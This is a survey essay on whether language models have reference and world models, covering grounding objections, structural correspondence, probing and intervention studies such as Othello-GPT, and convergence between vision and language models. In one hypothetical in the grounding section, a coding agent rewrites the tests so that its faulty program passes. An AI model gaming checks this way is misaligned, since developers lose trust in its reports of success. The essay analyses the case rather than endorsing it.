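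In every kind of training, the learning algorithm receives a signal about success. This alone doesn't make the signal the target, because animals also learn through signals. For example, a sweet taste rewards an animal for eating, though saccharin produces the taste without the food. The important question is what the signal depends on and how often it goes wrong.

### Images, sensors and tools

Goldstein and Levinstein call the grounding objection fragile because it doesn't apply to systems with inputs other than text. GPT-4o and Gemini process images as well as words. Google's PaLM-E controls a robot arm, and the newer Gemini Robotics models also control robots. Coding agents write code, run tests and revise their work over many steps. The octopus argument assumes that a system receives and produces only linguistic forms, which isn't true of systems with cameras or robot arms.

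Mollo and Millière argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Developers can train a model to tell whether a picture and a caption came together in the data. If somebody posts a photograph of Kraków with the caption "Warsaw", the model does well by matching them. The photograph gives the model a causal connection to Kraków that doesn't pass through a writer, but the pairing in the data still determines whether the model's answer counts as correct.

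A robot's actions can fail in ways that don't depend on what anyone wrote. If someone asks PaLM-E for a bag of potato chips and its gripper closes on a sponge, it has failed. Training may or may not take account of that failure. Developers might train a robot to imitate recorded movements, which again measures success by agreement with a record. They might instead reward it when a sensor registers that the bag has arrived. The sensor can be faulty, but in normal conditions its reading depends on whether the bag is there.

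When a coding agent edits a file, the text in the file is the thing it is working on, not a record of something else. If one of the agent's internal states is wrong about whether a function exists, running the code may produce an error message, and the agent can try again. So a system whose inputs and outputs are all text can still deal directly with part of the world, provided that part consists of text.

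An agent that searches the web for Poland's capital gets more recent text, which helps if the capital has moved, but it still relies on what people wrote. Corrections during use may also have no lasting effect. Goldstein and Levinstein describe current agents as starting each session without memory of earlier ones, so what an agent learns from an error message is lost after the session unless developers use it in later training.

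### What remains of the objection

The octopus argument still applies to some extent to subjects that a system encounters only in text. A camera on the beach would show the octopus coconuts but not Peano. People today also know of Peano only through what others have said and written. They understand these accounts partly through concepts such as "person" and "proof", which they have used in dealing with actual people and proofs. A system with cameras and tools might have states that play a similar role, but whether its states for Peano use them is an empirical question.

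*Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that reference allows an internal state to be wrong about Poland's capital, whether or not the system understands what a capital is.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that neither greater capability nor a body would remove the basic difficulty. On his view, only people decide whether an output is correct and are accountable for it. He argues that AI systems lack a place in a practice where participants can challenge one another and have to stand by what they say. He leaves open whether future institutions could give them one.

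This may be right about making assertions, but it seems too strong as a condition on representation. A frog makes a mistake when it catches a pellet, even though nobody holds it accountable. Fenoglio's emphasis on people is more helpful for training, because developers choose what to reward, whereas nobody chose what would feed frogs. Suppose developers reward a coding agent for passing tests, and it rewrites the tests so that its faulty program passes. The developers would say it had failed at the task they meant to set. But the agent needn't have misrepresented anything, since its states about the tests, the program and the fault may have been accurate.

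## Whether matching the world's structure is enough

Researchers who say that a language model represents space or colour usually point to its activations rather than its training. They have found that the activations for different words are arranged somewhat like the things the words stand for. Philosophers call this match a structural correspondence. Williams notes that Søgaard has used it to answer the octopus argument, because it doesn't require any contact between the model and the things.

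### Four cities and four vectors

Suppose one layer of a small network has only two units and produces these activations for the names of four Polish cities.

| City | Latitude | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk | 54.4° N | (2, 9) |
| Warsaw | 52.2° N | (7, 6) |
| Łódź | 51.8° N | (4, 5) |
| Kraków | 50.1° N | (6, 1) |

Let *f* be the pairing in the table, so that *f* takes the vector (7, 6) to Warsaw. Let *R* hold between two vectors when the first has the larger second number, and let *S* hold between two cities when the first is north of the other. The pairing is a structural correspondence because, for any two of the vectors *a* and *b*,

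*R*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*))

The second numbers in the table match the cities' order from north to south. Gdańsk, for example, is the farthest north and has the largest second number. The first numbers match the order from west to east. The relation between the vectors and the relation between the cities can be of completely different kinds, since only their pattern has to match. In real networks the match is approximate, so researchers measure how close it is.

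### Newman's problem

Bertrand Russell held that people know only the structure of the physical world. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that this would be almost no knowledge, because any collection with enough items has some relation with the required structure.

The four cities show why. Even if the vectors are paired with the wrong cities, so that (7, 6) goes with Gdańsk, (6, 1) with Warsaw, (2, 9) with Łódź and (4, 5) with Kraków, a relation among the vectors can still match "is north of" perfectly. It can be defined by listing the pairs it holds between: (7, 6) has it to the other three vectors, (6, 1) has it to (2, 9) and (4, 5), and (2, 9) has it to (4, 5). There are 12 ordered pairs of vectors, and a relation can include or leave out each of them, so there are 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, relations, and any pattern among the cities will match at least one.

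Allowing only simple relations, such as being farther along in some direction, would exclude the relation just described, because no direction in the plane puts the four vectors in that order. But this restriction excludes less in a large network, where there are many more directions to choose from. A linear probe on *d* units has *d* weights and a constant, so it can fit almost any *d* + 1 numbers exactly. The smallest Llama 2 model has 4,096 units in each layer of activations that researchers usually probe, so a probe could assign the correct latitudes to 4,097 cities even if their vectors were random.

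Such a probe would fail on cities it hadn't seen. Researchers therefore test probes on new items, and a match that extends to these is not just a result of how the probe was fitted. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) also argues that Newman's objection doesn't apply to its results, which match models' word representations with brain scans. But even a match that holds for new items might have no effect on what the model does.

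### Williams's two tests

Williams raises the further difficulty that a model's activations might match the world only as a side effect of matching text. People use "turquoise" and "teal" in similar sentences because the colours are similar, so the statistics of colour words partly match the colours. Activations that match those statistics will therefore partly match the colours too, even if the model uses only the match with text.

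He therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, and he adapts two tests from Shea. One of these, causal sensitivity, requires that later processing depend on the relation among the internal states. Shea imagines neurons whose slight differences in hue happen to match some pattern in the person's surroundings. The hues would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them.

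Success relevance means that the system does well at its tasks because its internal structure matches the target. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

Rats may pass both tests. Each "place cell" in a rat's hippocampus is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected to each other. In some models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find a short path before the rat moves. If those models are right, planning depends on the connections, and the rat finds good routes because the connections match the layout of its surroundings.

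For a language model that has only learned to predict text, success means giving probable continuations, whether or not they are true.

### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared colour words with colours in three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. For the colours, they used a survey in which 51 people named 330 samples. They placed each sample in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where distance roughly reflects how different two colours look. For the words, they recorded the models' activations on 366 simple sentences per colour, built from templates such as "the … is red".

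They then took the 18 most common colour words and checked whether pairs with similar activations also named similar colours. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. RoBERTa reached 0.33 on single words without a sentence, but scores for single words varied widely between layers.

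Their second method was to train a linear map from activations to CIELAB positions. They scored it by the share of variation it explained, minus the share it explained when they shuffled the colours. The best score was 0.78.

Much simpler models gave the most informative results. A table of how often each colour word appears near every other word scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on the linear map. FastText, an older method that gives every word a single fixed vector, scored 0.72 on the linear map and 0.23 on the similarity ranking, almost the same as BERT. So counting neighbouring words is enough to produce most of the match. The match was also worse for words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", as one would expect if it came through text.

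Abdou and colleagues didn't intervene on the models, so their study meets neither of Williams's tests. But the study doesn't show that the models represent only words, either. The paper cites research in which people blind from birth had a good grasp of which colours are similar. They must have learned much of this from other people's talk, but it would be strange to conclude that their beliefs are about words.

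### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used much larger models and far more data. They trained only linear probes, on existing Llama 2 and Pythia models, although Williams describes them as training the language models themselves. They fed in the names of 39,585 places around the world and fitted the probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They also fitted probes for places in the United States and New York City, and for the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

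Probes trained on the largest Llama 2 model and tested on names they hadn't seen had an R² (the share of variation that the probe predicts) of 0.91 for the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for New York. For dates, R² was between 0.75 and 0.89. More flexible probes did little better. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an earlier study of smaller models, had found only limited geographic information about 3,527 cities.

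Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could score well without the model containing a map. If the activations showed only which country a place is in, the probe could learn the coordinates of each country's centre and assign them to every place in that country. The geometry would then come from the probe's training labels. To check this, they trained the probe with one country left out at a time and tested it on places in that country.

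Gurnee and Tegmark measured a place's error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe was trained without any places from the country. The probe tended to put the omitted countries in the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself contains the geometry, and they acknowledge that a hierarchy of regions could give the same result. For New York boroughs, the error rose to 0.433, close to random guessing.

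They also intervened on individual units. They gave the model prompts saying that a song, a film and a book "was written in 19" and held one date-sensitive unit at various values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works. In another test, they set a place-sensitive unit to zero. After the words "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", the penalty for the correct word, "Europe", rose by 1.97. If the penalty is in nats, the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its original value. This was one of the largest effects they found.

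These interventions partly meet the test of causal sensitivity. They show that some units affect predictions about dates and places, but not that the model uses the whole arrangement of places that the probes recover. The study doesn't test success relevance, because text also contains a map. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier researchers who recovered rough maps from how often place names occur together. One of these studies, by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, recovered a map of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*, so the statistics of text can evidently match a map of a place that doesn't exist.

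Chen and colleagues, whose 2023 experiment Williams discusses, came closer to testing success relevance. They trained similar probes on two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and then shifted the activations for a city towards or away from the values that the probes associated with its true location. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them closer helped only slightly. This meets the test of causal sensitivity. But Chen and colleagues scored the answers on whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text. They also didn't try strengthening or weakening the match with word statistics, so both explanations remain possible.

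More recent work measures the match better. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curves and curved surfaces, instead of straight directions, to a Llama 2 model's activations, using 29,503 dated works and 17,381 American places from Gurnee and Tegmark's data. A better fit describes the internal map better, but no fit by itself meets either of Williams's tests.

### Capital cities

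*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gave each word a fixed vector and found that Paris − France + Italy was closest to Rome. The same operation for Florida gave Tallahassee, the state capital, rather than the better-known Miami.

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" in the 24-layer model GPT2-Medium. The researchers found it by reading off the word the model would have produced if its processing had stopped at each layer. The word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" at layer 19. They tested the vector on nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". Nothing in this prompt suggests capitals, so if "Beijing" becomes more likely, the vector is responsible.

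The effect was real but unreliable. Across 248 countries and territories, the correct capital rose on average from about 10th to 3rd among the model's predictions, but came first only 21.3% of the time. The vector had little or no effect in 37% of cases, and in some others it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The method worked less well for capitals in GPT-J, a larger model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that many failures involve countries that the training text seldom mentions. They also found that how a name splits into tokens affects the results.

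The failures don't favour either explanation. A model that relies on word statistics should do badly on countries that are rarely mentioned, but so should a model that represents countries, because it would have had little chance to learn about them.

The results for US states are more informative. The vector had a real effect in 80% of these cases, and the correct capital's average rank rose from about 17th to 4th. Most state capitals are not their state's largest city, so the vector probably does more than promote the best-known city. It still might not represent the relation between a state and its capital, because many texts state that Albany is the capital of New York. The results are evidence against a crude association between names, but they could still come from the statistics of text as a whole.

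*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) shows a similar effect in ordinary sentences. Adding a country–capital vector made GPT-J continue a sentence about visiting Grenada with its capital, St. George's, and one about Mongolia with Ulaanbaatar. These selected examples show that the effect can extend to countries that people seldom write about. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) tested the original arithmetic on pairs such as Athens and Greece, both alone and after the words "She travelled to". It worked slightly better on the names alone for common capitals.

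The two intervention studies give some evidence of causal sensitivity, since adding the vector changes the output. But Williams's account requires the model to respond to a relation between vectors, such as the offset from "France" to "Paris", and he only speculates that the model calculates such offsets. Neither study tests success relevance, because neither compares matching the actual capitals with matching what people write.

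### Do models converge on reality?

The studies discussed so far each compare one model with the world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compare models with each other in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They observe that different networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable, and propose that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and models of the two become alike because the same world produces both.

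To compare a vision model with a language model, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each item, one finds the *k* pictures that the vision model places closest to it and the *k* captions that the language model places closest to its caption. The alignment score is the average overlap:

alignment = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*<sub>image</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>text</sub>(*i*)| / *k*

where *n* is the number of items and the two *N*s are the sets of neighbours. With 1,024 items and *k* = 10, two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text aligned better with vision models. They also compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones resembled one another more.

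They explain convergence by arguing that a model that has to do many tasks has fewer ways to do them all well, and that larger models are more likely to find a good solution. They admit that convergence may have limits, because different senses carry different information. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

The models might instead agree because they share data. Two language models trained on much the same web pages will learn the same facts and the same mistakes. This is less of a problem for vision and language models, which *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) describes as trained on separate bodies of data. But separate data aren't necessarily independent, because people tend to photograph and write about the same things. If tourists mostly photograph and describe a city's old centre, both models will represent the city as mostly old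 centre.

Shared habits probably don't explain all the agreement. Lemons and limes look alike in photographs and turn up in similar sentences largely because of what the fruits are like. So the world is a plausible common cause of some of the similarity, but this doesn't make it what the models represent. Landau and Keren extend their objection about correlation to alignment, which they argue shows only that two systems organise their inputs in similar ways. They suggest the more modest reading that models converge on similar useful structures.

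*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that models share structure but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. One of its objections is that the underlying reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because maps of a coast can become more alike as they become more accurate, even though the coast isn't a map.

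Newer studies dispute how much models converge. Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), argue that larger networks have more chances to match by accident, which is a practical version of Newman's problem. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, and the networks still agreed mainly about which items are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes a similar correction. It compares 12 language models with 17 vision models, and for each of the 204 pairs it shuffles the captions among the pictures 500 times to measure how high a score chance can produce. It concludes that models share structure more than exact geometry.

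*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that alignment drops as the number of items grows. With more items, the nearest neighbours are more alike, so the models' representations have to match in finer detail. It also finds that the original trend doesn't continue in recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds instead that the trend does continue if the captions are clean and informative. Both papers find that a vision model and a language model are less aligned than two models of the same kind.

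Researchers also disagree about whether a simple transformation can line up the two kinds of model. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, find that no linear map can line up existing models. They attribute this to the data and expect it to persist however large the models become. However, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a rotation approximately lines up the two kinds in what it calls Jacobian space. A rotation is a linear map, so the two results presumably concern different aspects of the networks' activity.

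The evidence supports partial convergence, especially about which things are similar, better than convergence on a single picture of reality. Alignment scores also meet neither of Williams's tests, though some related findings come closer to meeting them. Gideoni and colleagues report that systems combining vision and language fail less often when their components are better aligned. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single linear map let a language model use a vision model's activations to caption pictures. This shows that later processing can use what the two models have in common, but it doesn't show whether a model trained only on text uses it to keep track of the world.

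### An experiment that could decide

Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match either the world or the statistics of text more closely, then testing which change improves the model's success more. The comparison works only where the world and the text differ, so a decisive experiment needs a subject on which writers are systematically wrong. Australia's capital is a weak test case. Even if writers mention Sydney more often, encyclopaedias name Canberra as the capital, so text as a whole is accurate on this point.

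It also needs text that contains evidence of the truth. If every source shared the error, finding it in the model's activations would not show whether the model was misrepresenting the world or correctly representing the text.

Researchers could write a suitable corpus themselves. Suppose it describes many Polish towns and consistently places industrial ones, such as Łódź, 100 kilometres too far north, which puts Łódź north of Warsaw. But the corpus also gives correct distances and journey times, from which a careful reader could work out the towns' true positions. The researchers train a model from scratch on this corpus, by next-token prediction alone. They then fit a probe for latitude using only the towns that the corpus places correctly, and apply it to the industrial towns. The probe can't have learned the industrial towns' positions from the researchers, because its training labels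 included none of those towns.

The probe would show which map the activations match. Researchers could then intervene on the activations to test which map the model uses. Suppose the model works from the true map and adds the writers' error only when it predicts what they will say. If the researchers change its activations to move Łódź 100 kilometres north, the model should make worse predictions about journey times. It should also predict the writers' mistaken claims less well, because it will add their error to a position that already includes it. If the model works from the writers' map, moving Łódź south to its true position should make its predictions worse instead. A model with separate statistics for each kind of sentence might show neither pattern.

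The towns' positions explain the journey times. This is a reply to the sceptic who could object that the journey times are text too, so the true map might only summarise them. If the model also used the map to predict kinds of sentence it had never seen, such as descriptions of which towns a northbound train passes first, it would be using it as a map of the towns. It is hard to see what further evidence could come from a model limited to text, although this would not satisfy someone who thinks that representation requires perception.

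The result would apply only to a model trained this way. If developers later rewarded the model for true answers, researchers would have to count placing Łódź south of Warsaw as a success, and the same intervention might then favour a different map.

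## Tests in small worlds where the true state is known

Several groups have trained networks on sequences that a program generates from a small domain, such as a board game, a street grid or simulated solar systems. Nobody knows all the facts behind text from the web, but here the experimenters know the hidden state, meaning the true state of the domain at each moment. In a board game, the sequence lists the moves, and the hidden state is the position of the pieces after each one. The experimenters can compare a network's activations with the true position, and can test positions that no training sequence leads to.

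### Prediction and shortcuts

These experiments test the claim that predicting data well requires modelling whatever generates the data. The claim is attractive because someone who tracks the board in a board game can continue a list of moves more easily than someone who only looks for patterns in the list. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved a theorem which, they argued, shows that the simplest good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note the theorem's influence but think its premises are unlikely to hold for neural networks (*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, 2025).

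Sceptics reply that a network may predict just as well by using shortcuts. On this view, it memorises a long list of correlations that don't reflect the process behind the sequences. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) calls these "surface statistics". In the extreme case, a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Othello has far too many possible games for such a table, but a network might still use rules that work in most positions without keeping track of the whole board.

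### What counts as a learned world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate their definition with a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the state of a living room, *w*, into an image, α(*w*). The first part of the network, *f*<sub>1</sub>, turns the image into activations. A world model is a simplified version of the world, here the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if some function *g* reads it off the activations correctly:

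*g*(*f*<sub>1</sub>(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

where φ takes the real room to the floor plan. So reading the robot's position off the activations has to give the same answer as looking for the robot in the room, at least approximately.

Both *g* and φ have to be simple. In practice *g* is often a linear probe, and φ is something people can describe. Without this restriction, *g* could be a second network that finds the robot by itself, and its success would reveal little about the first network.

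Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is learned only if no equally simple function could compute it from the input. It is emergent only if no equally simple function could compute it from the output, because a network trained to report the robot's position will contain that position somewhere. It is causal if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way the world model predicts.

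The condition about the input matters for the internal maps that Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama 2. Word counts already contain rough maps, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say it would take more work to show that the model learned its own maps.

One of their examples is a network that predicts the next character of Amazon reviews. The activation of a single unit showed whether the reviewer was pleased. Holding this unit at one made the network write favourable reviews, and holding it at zero made it write unfavourable ones. The unit is a causal model of the reviewer's mood, but it is incomplete because mood alone doesn't determine the next letter. For general-purpose systems, they expect at most "local" world models, which operate only on some kinds of input.

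### Othello-GPT

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board. Black's discs start on D4 and E5, White's on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games of random legal moves and trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Its input was a list of squares, encoded as 60 arbitrary tokens. The input didn't specify that C5 is next to D5 or that there was a board. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

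To check whether the network had memorised its games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opens on C5, which removes a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. The training data may have included some of the same positions, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but it didn't include the same sequences of moves.

They then trained probes to say whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer of the network. Probes with one extra layer of their own had an error rate of 1.7% at the best network layer, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This suggests that training produced most of the information about colours, so the probe wasn't just computing the board from the list of moves.

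The interventions are stronger evidence. In 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions contained 0.12 mistakes on average, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, they used boards that no legal game can reach, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

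No training game contains these unreachable boards, so the network can't have learned which moves usually follow them. It must compute legal moves from what its activations indicate about the squares. This meets Williams's test of causal sensitivity, and probably the test of success relevance too, because the board determines which moves are legal.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong categories. Othello-GPT mainly encodes squares as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. Linear probes for the player and opponent categories were right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 75% for black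 and white. Adding a single vector at each layer changed a disc's owner in the model's representation, and the model then made an average of 0.10 mistakes. So when a probe fails, the network may still contain the information in a form that the experimenters haven't considered.

The finding holds for more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision.

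### Many local rules

Othello-GPT doesn't always compute the whole board before it finds the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where a probe could read the whole board with the earliest layer where the network had the right legal moves. From about the thirtieth move on, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in a game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. But changing the board in the activations still changed the network's predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.11 mistakes, compared with 1.99 without the change. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

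Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a 2024 study of Othello-GPT concluded that its internal computations amount to a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take the milder view that the network combines a world model with brittle heuristics.

The discovery that a network uses many local rules is compatible with a representation of the board, unless the rules get their answers without one. For example, a player can move to the corner square A1 if, along the row, column or diagonal, the next one to six squares hold the opponent's discs and the square after them holds one of the player's own. That makes six patterns in each of three directions, so a list of 18 local rules gives the right answer for A1 in every position. A network that used this list would need to represent what is on the squares in order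 to apply the rules. A rule that most empty squares are legal moves near the end of a game doesn't require this.

### Two boards with the same legal moves

Counting a network's legal predictions is a poor way to find out whether it represents the board, because different boards can allow the same moves. This can happen after a single move. If Black opens on C5 in one game and on D6 in another, both moves trap the white disc on D5 and turn it black, and White has the same legal replies in both games.

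| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black's opening | C5 | D6 |
| Black discs | C5, D4, D5, E5 | D4, D5, D6, E5 |
| White discs | E4 | E4 |
| White's legal replies | C4, C6, E6 | C4, C6, E6 |
| Black's legal moves if White plays C6 | C7, D6, E3, F4 | B6, C5, E3, F4 |

A network that treated the two boards as the same would make no mistake about White's reply. If White then played on C4, it would still make none, because Black could play on B3, C3, D3, E3 or F3 in both games. The difference first matters if White plays on C6. A network that had stored only the legal replies, and not what was on each square, could not then determine whether Black could play on C7.

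Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that next-move accuracy can be badly misleading. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random and stores nothing about the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

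They also prove that a model has fully recovered the rules if its next-token predictions are right after every possible sequence. But a model can be nearly right about the next token and still be far from recovering the rules. A better test has to follow two states until their legal continuations differ. In domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that, for any two states that really are distinct, some continuation is legal from one but not the other.

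### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied this idea to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. They used New York taxi records and a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence contained a starting point, a destination, and then directions such as "north" and "east". The taxi records don't include the routes, so the researchers generated them in three ways: as shortest paths, as shortest paths with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and as random walks.

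They measured two things besides legal turns. Compression tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. Distinction tests whether it allows different continuations from different situations. For distinction, the table gives recall, the share of the true differences that the model reproduces. A perfect model scores 1 on both.

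| Training routes | Top prediction is a legal turn | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with random detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

All three models do very well on the usual tests. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. But when the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one, it usually failed to reach the destination by real streets, even though a map would have shown another route. A probe that recovers the current intersection shows that the model has information about where it is, but not that it has information about how the streets connect.

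The low distinction scores are harder to interpret. A legal turn away from the destination will rarely occur on a shortest path, so a model that predicted shortest paths perfectly would give it almost no probability. Because the test counts a turn as allowed only if the model gives it more than 1%, the model would score lower for matching its data. Random walks avoid this problem because they can include any legal turn.

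Even the model trained on random walks scored only 0.50 on compression. The test is strict because it samples 30 continuations after one route, and the model fails if even one is a mismatch after the other route. If each continuation independently had a 2% chance of a mismatch, the model would fail about 45% of the time, so a score of 0.50 is compatible with a mostly correct map.

The researchers drew the street map implied by the routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required it. The map for the random-walk model contained streets labelled with impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. They also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, and it looked much more like Manhattan. The model's mistakes therefore weren't just random errors in following a correct map.

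The same study tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and 1.00 on distinction recall, and almost always produced legal games even when the researchers replaced half its moves. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27, and only 5% of its games were legal when they replaced a tenth of its moves. Experts avoid many legal moves, so their games contain less evidence about the rules. But the championship version also trained on far fewer games, about 140,000 compared with 20 million, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

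### Orbits without forces

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he knew that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, which also applies to problems other than orbits. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained the transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

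They then tested the network's inductive bias, the kind of pattern a learner falls back on when it has few examples. They trained it further on a small amount of data about a new quantity and looked at how it predicted the rest. A network that organised orbits by the planets' positions, velocities and masses should do well with any quantity that depends on these in a simple way.

Force is such a quantity. By Newton's law,

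*F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers gave the network 1% of the forces on the planets in our own solar system, scaled so that the largest force on each planet was 1. After this scaling, the masses no longer matter. The force always points towards the sun and is a quarter as strong at twice the distance. The network's predictions were still poor.

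In a larger experiment, the researchers trained the network on the sizes of forces in thousands of systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)). A simpler method that had access to the true positions, velocities and masses recovered the right law every time. The network probably doesn't use the five formulas either, because this kind of search returns a formula even when no simple law fits.

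One objection to the larger experiment is that the network could hardly learn a planet's mass from its orbit, because the mass has almost no effect on the orbit, although the force depends on it. A follow-up experiment largely answers this objection. The researchers trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and their masses affect the paths. They also gave it two correct values from each sequence before having it predict the rest, but the formula that fitted its predictions was still wrong.

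These results are good evidence against the claim that accurate prediction requires modelling causes, as is Kepler's success in predicting orbits without Newton's law. But a network that doesn't represent forces might still represent planets. The network also did badly on simple quantities calculated directly from positions, velocities and masses, which is more damaging to the idea that it represents the planets. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

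*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) treats the cause of the failure as unknown and, as its subtitle says, looks to inductive biases as a guide to what world models transformers learn. The network's design may be important. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Lemos and others that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, using a network with his laws of motion built in.

They also tried their test on Othello. They labelled every board 0 or 1 at random, trained a network further on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, about the same as an untrained one. It scored 0.62 at telling different boards apart, worse than the untrained network's 0.84. It was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal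 moves, like the two in the table above. When the researchers trained another network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

This result is compatible with the probes that read the board almost perfectly, because a network can use the board to choose legal moves and still rely on something else when it learns a new task from 100 examples. The Othello test was also narrow, since it used only 210 openings, all with the same ten moves in different orders. The interventions are better evidence of what a network's states represent while it predicts moves. The inductive-bias test is more useful for predicting how the network will behave on a new task.

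Freeborn's hypothesis in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) fits this mixed record. He argues that networks often have internal models that track real regularities, but that these models tend to consist of fragments, each reliable in some area, instead of a few general principles. He calls this "fractured understanding".

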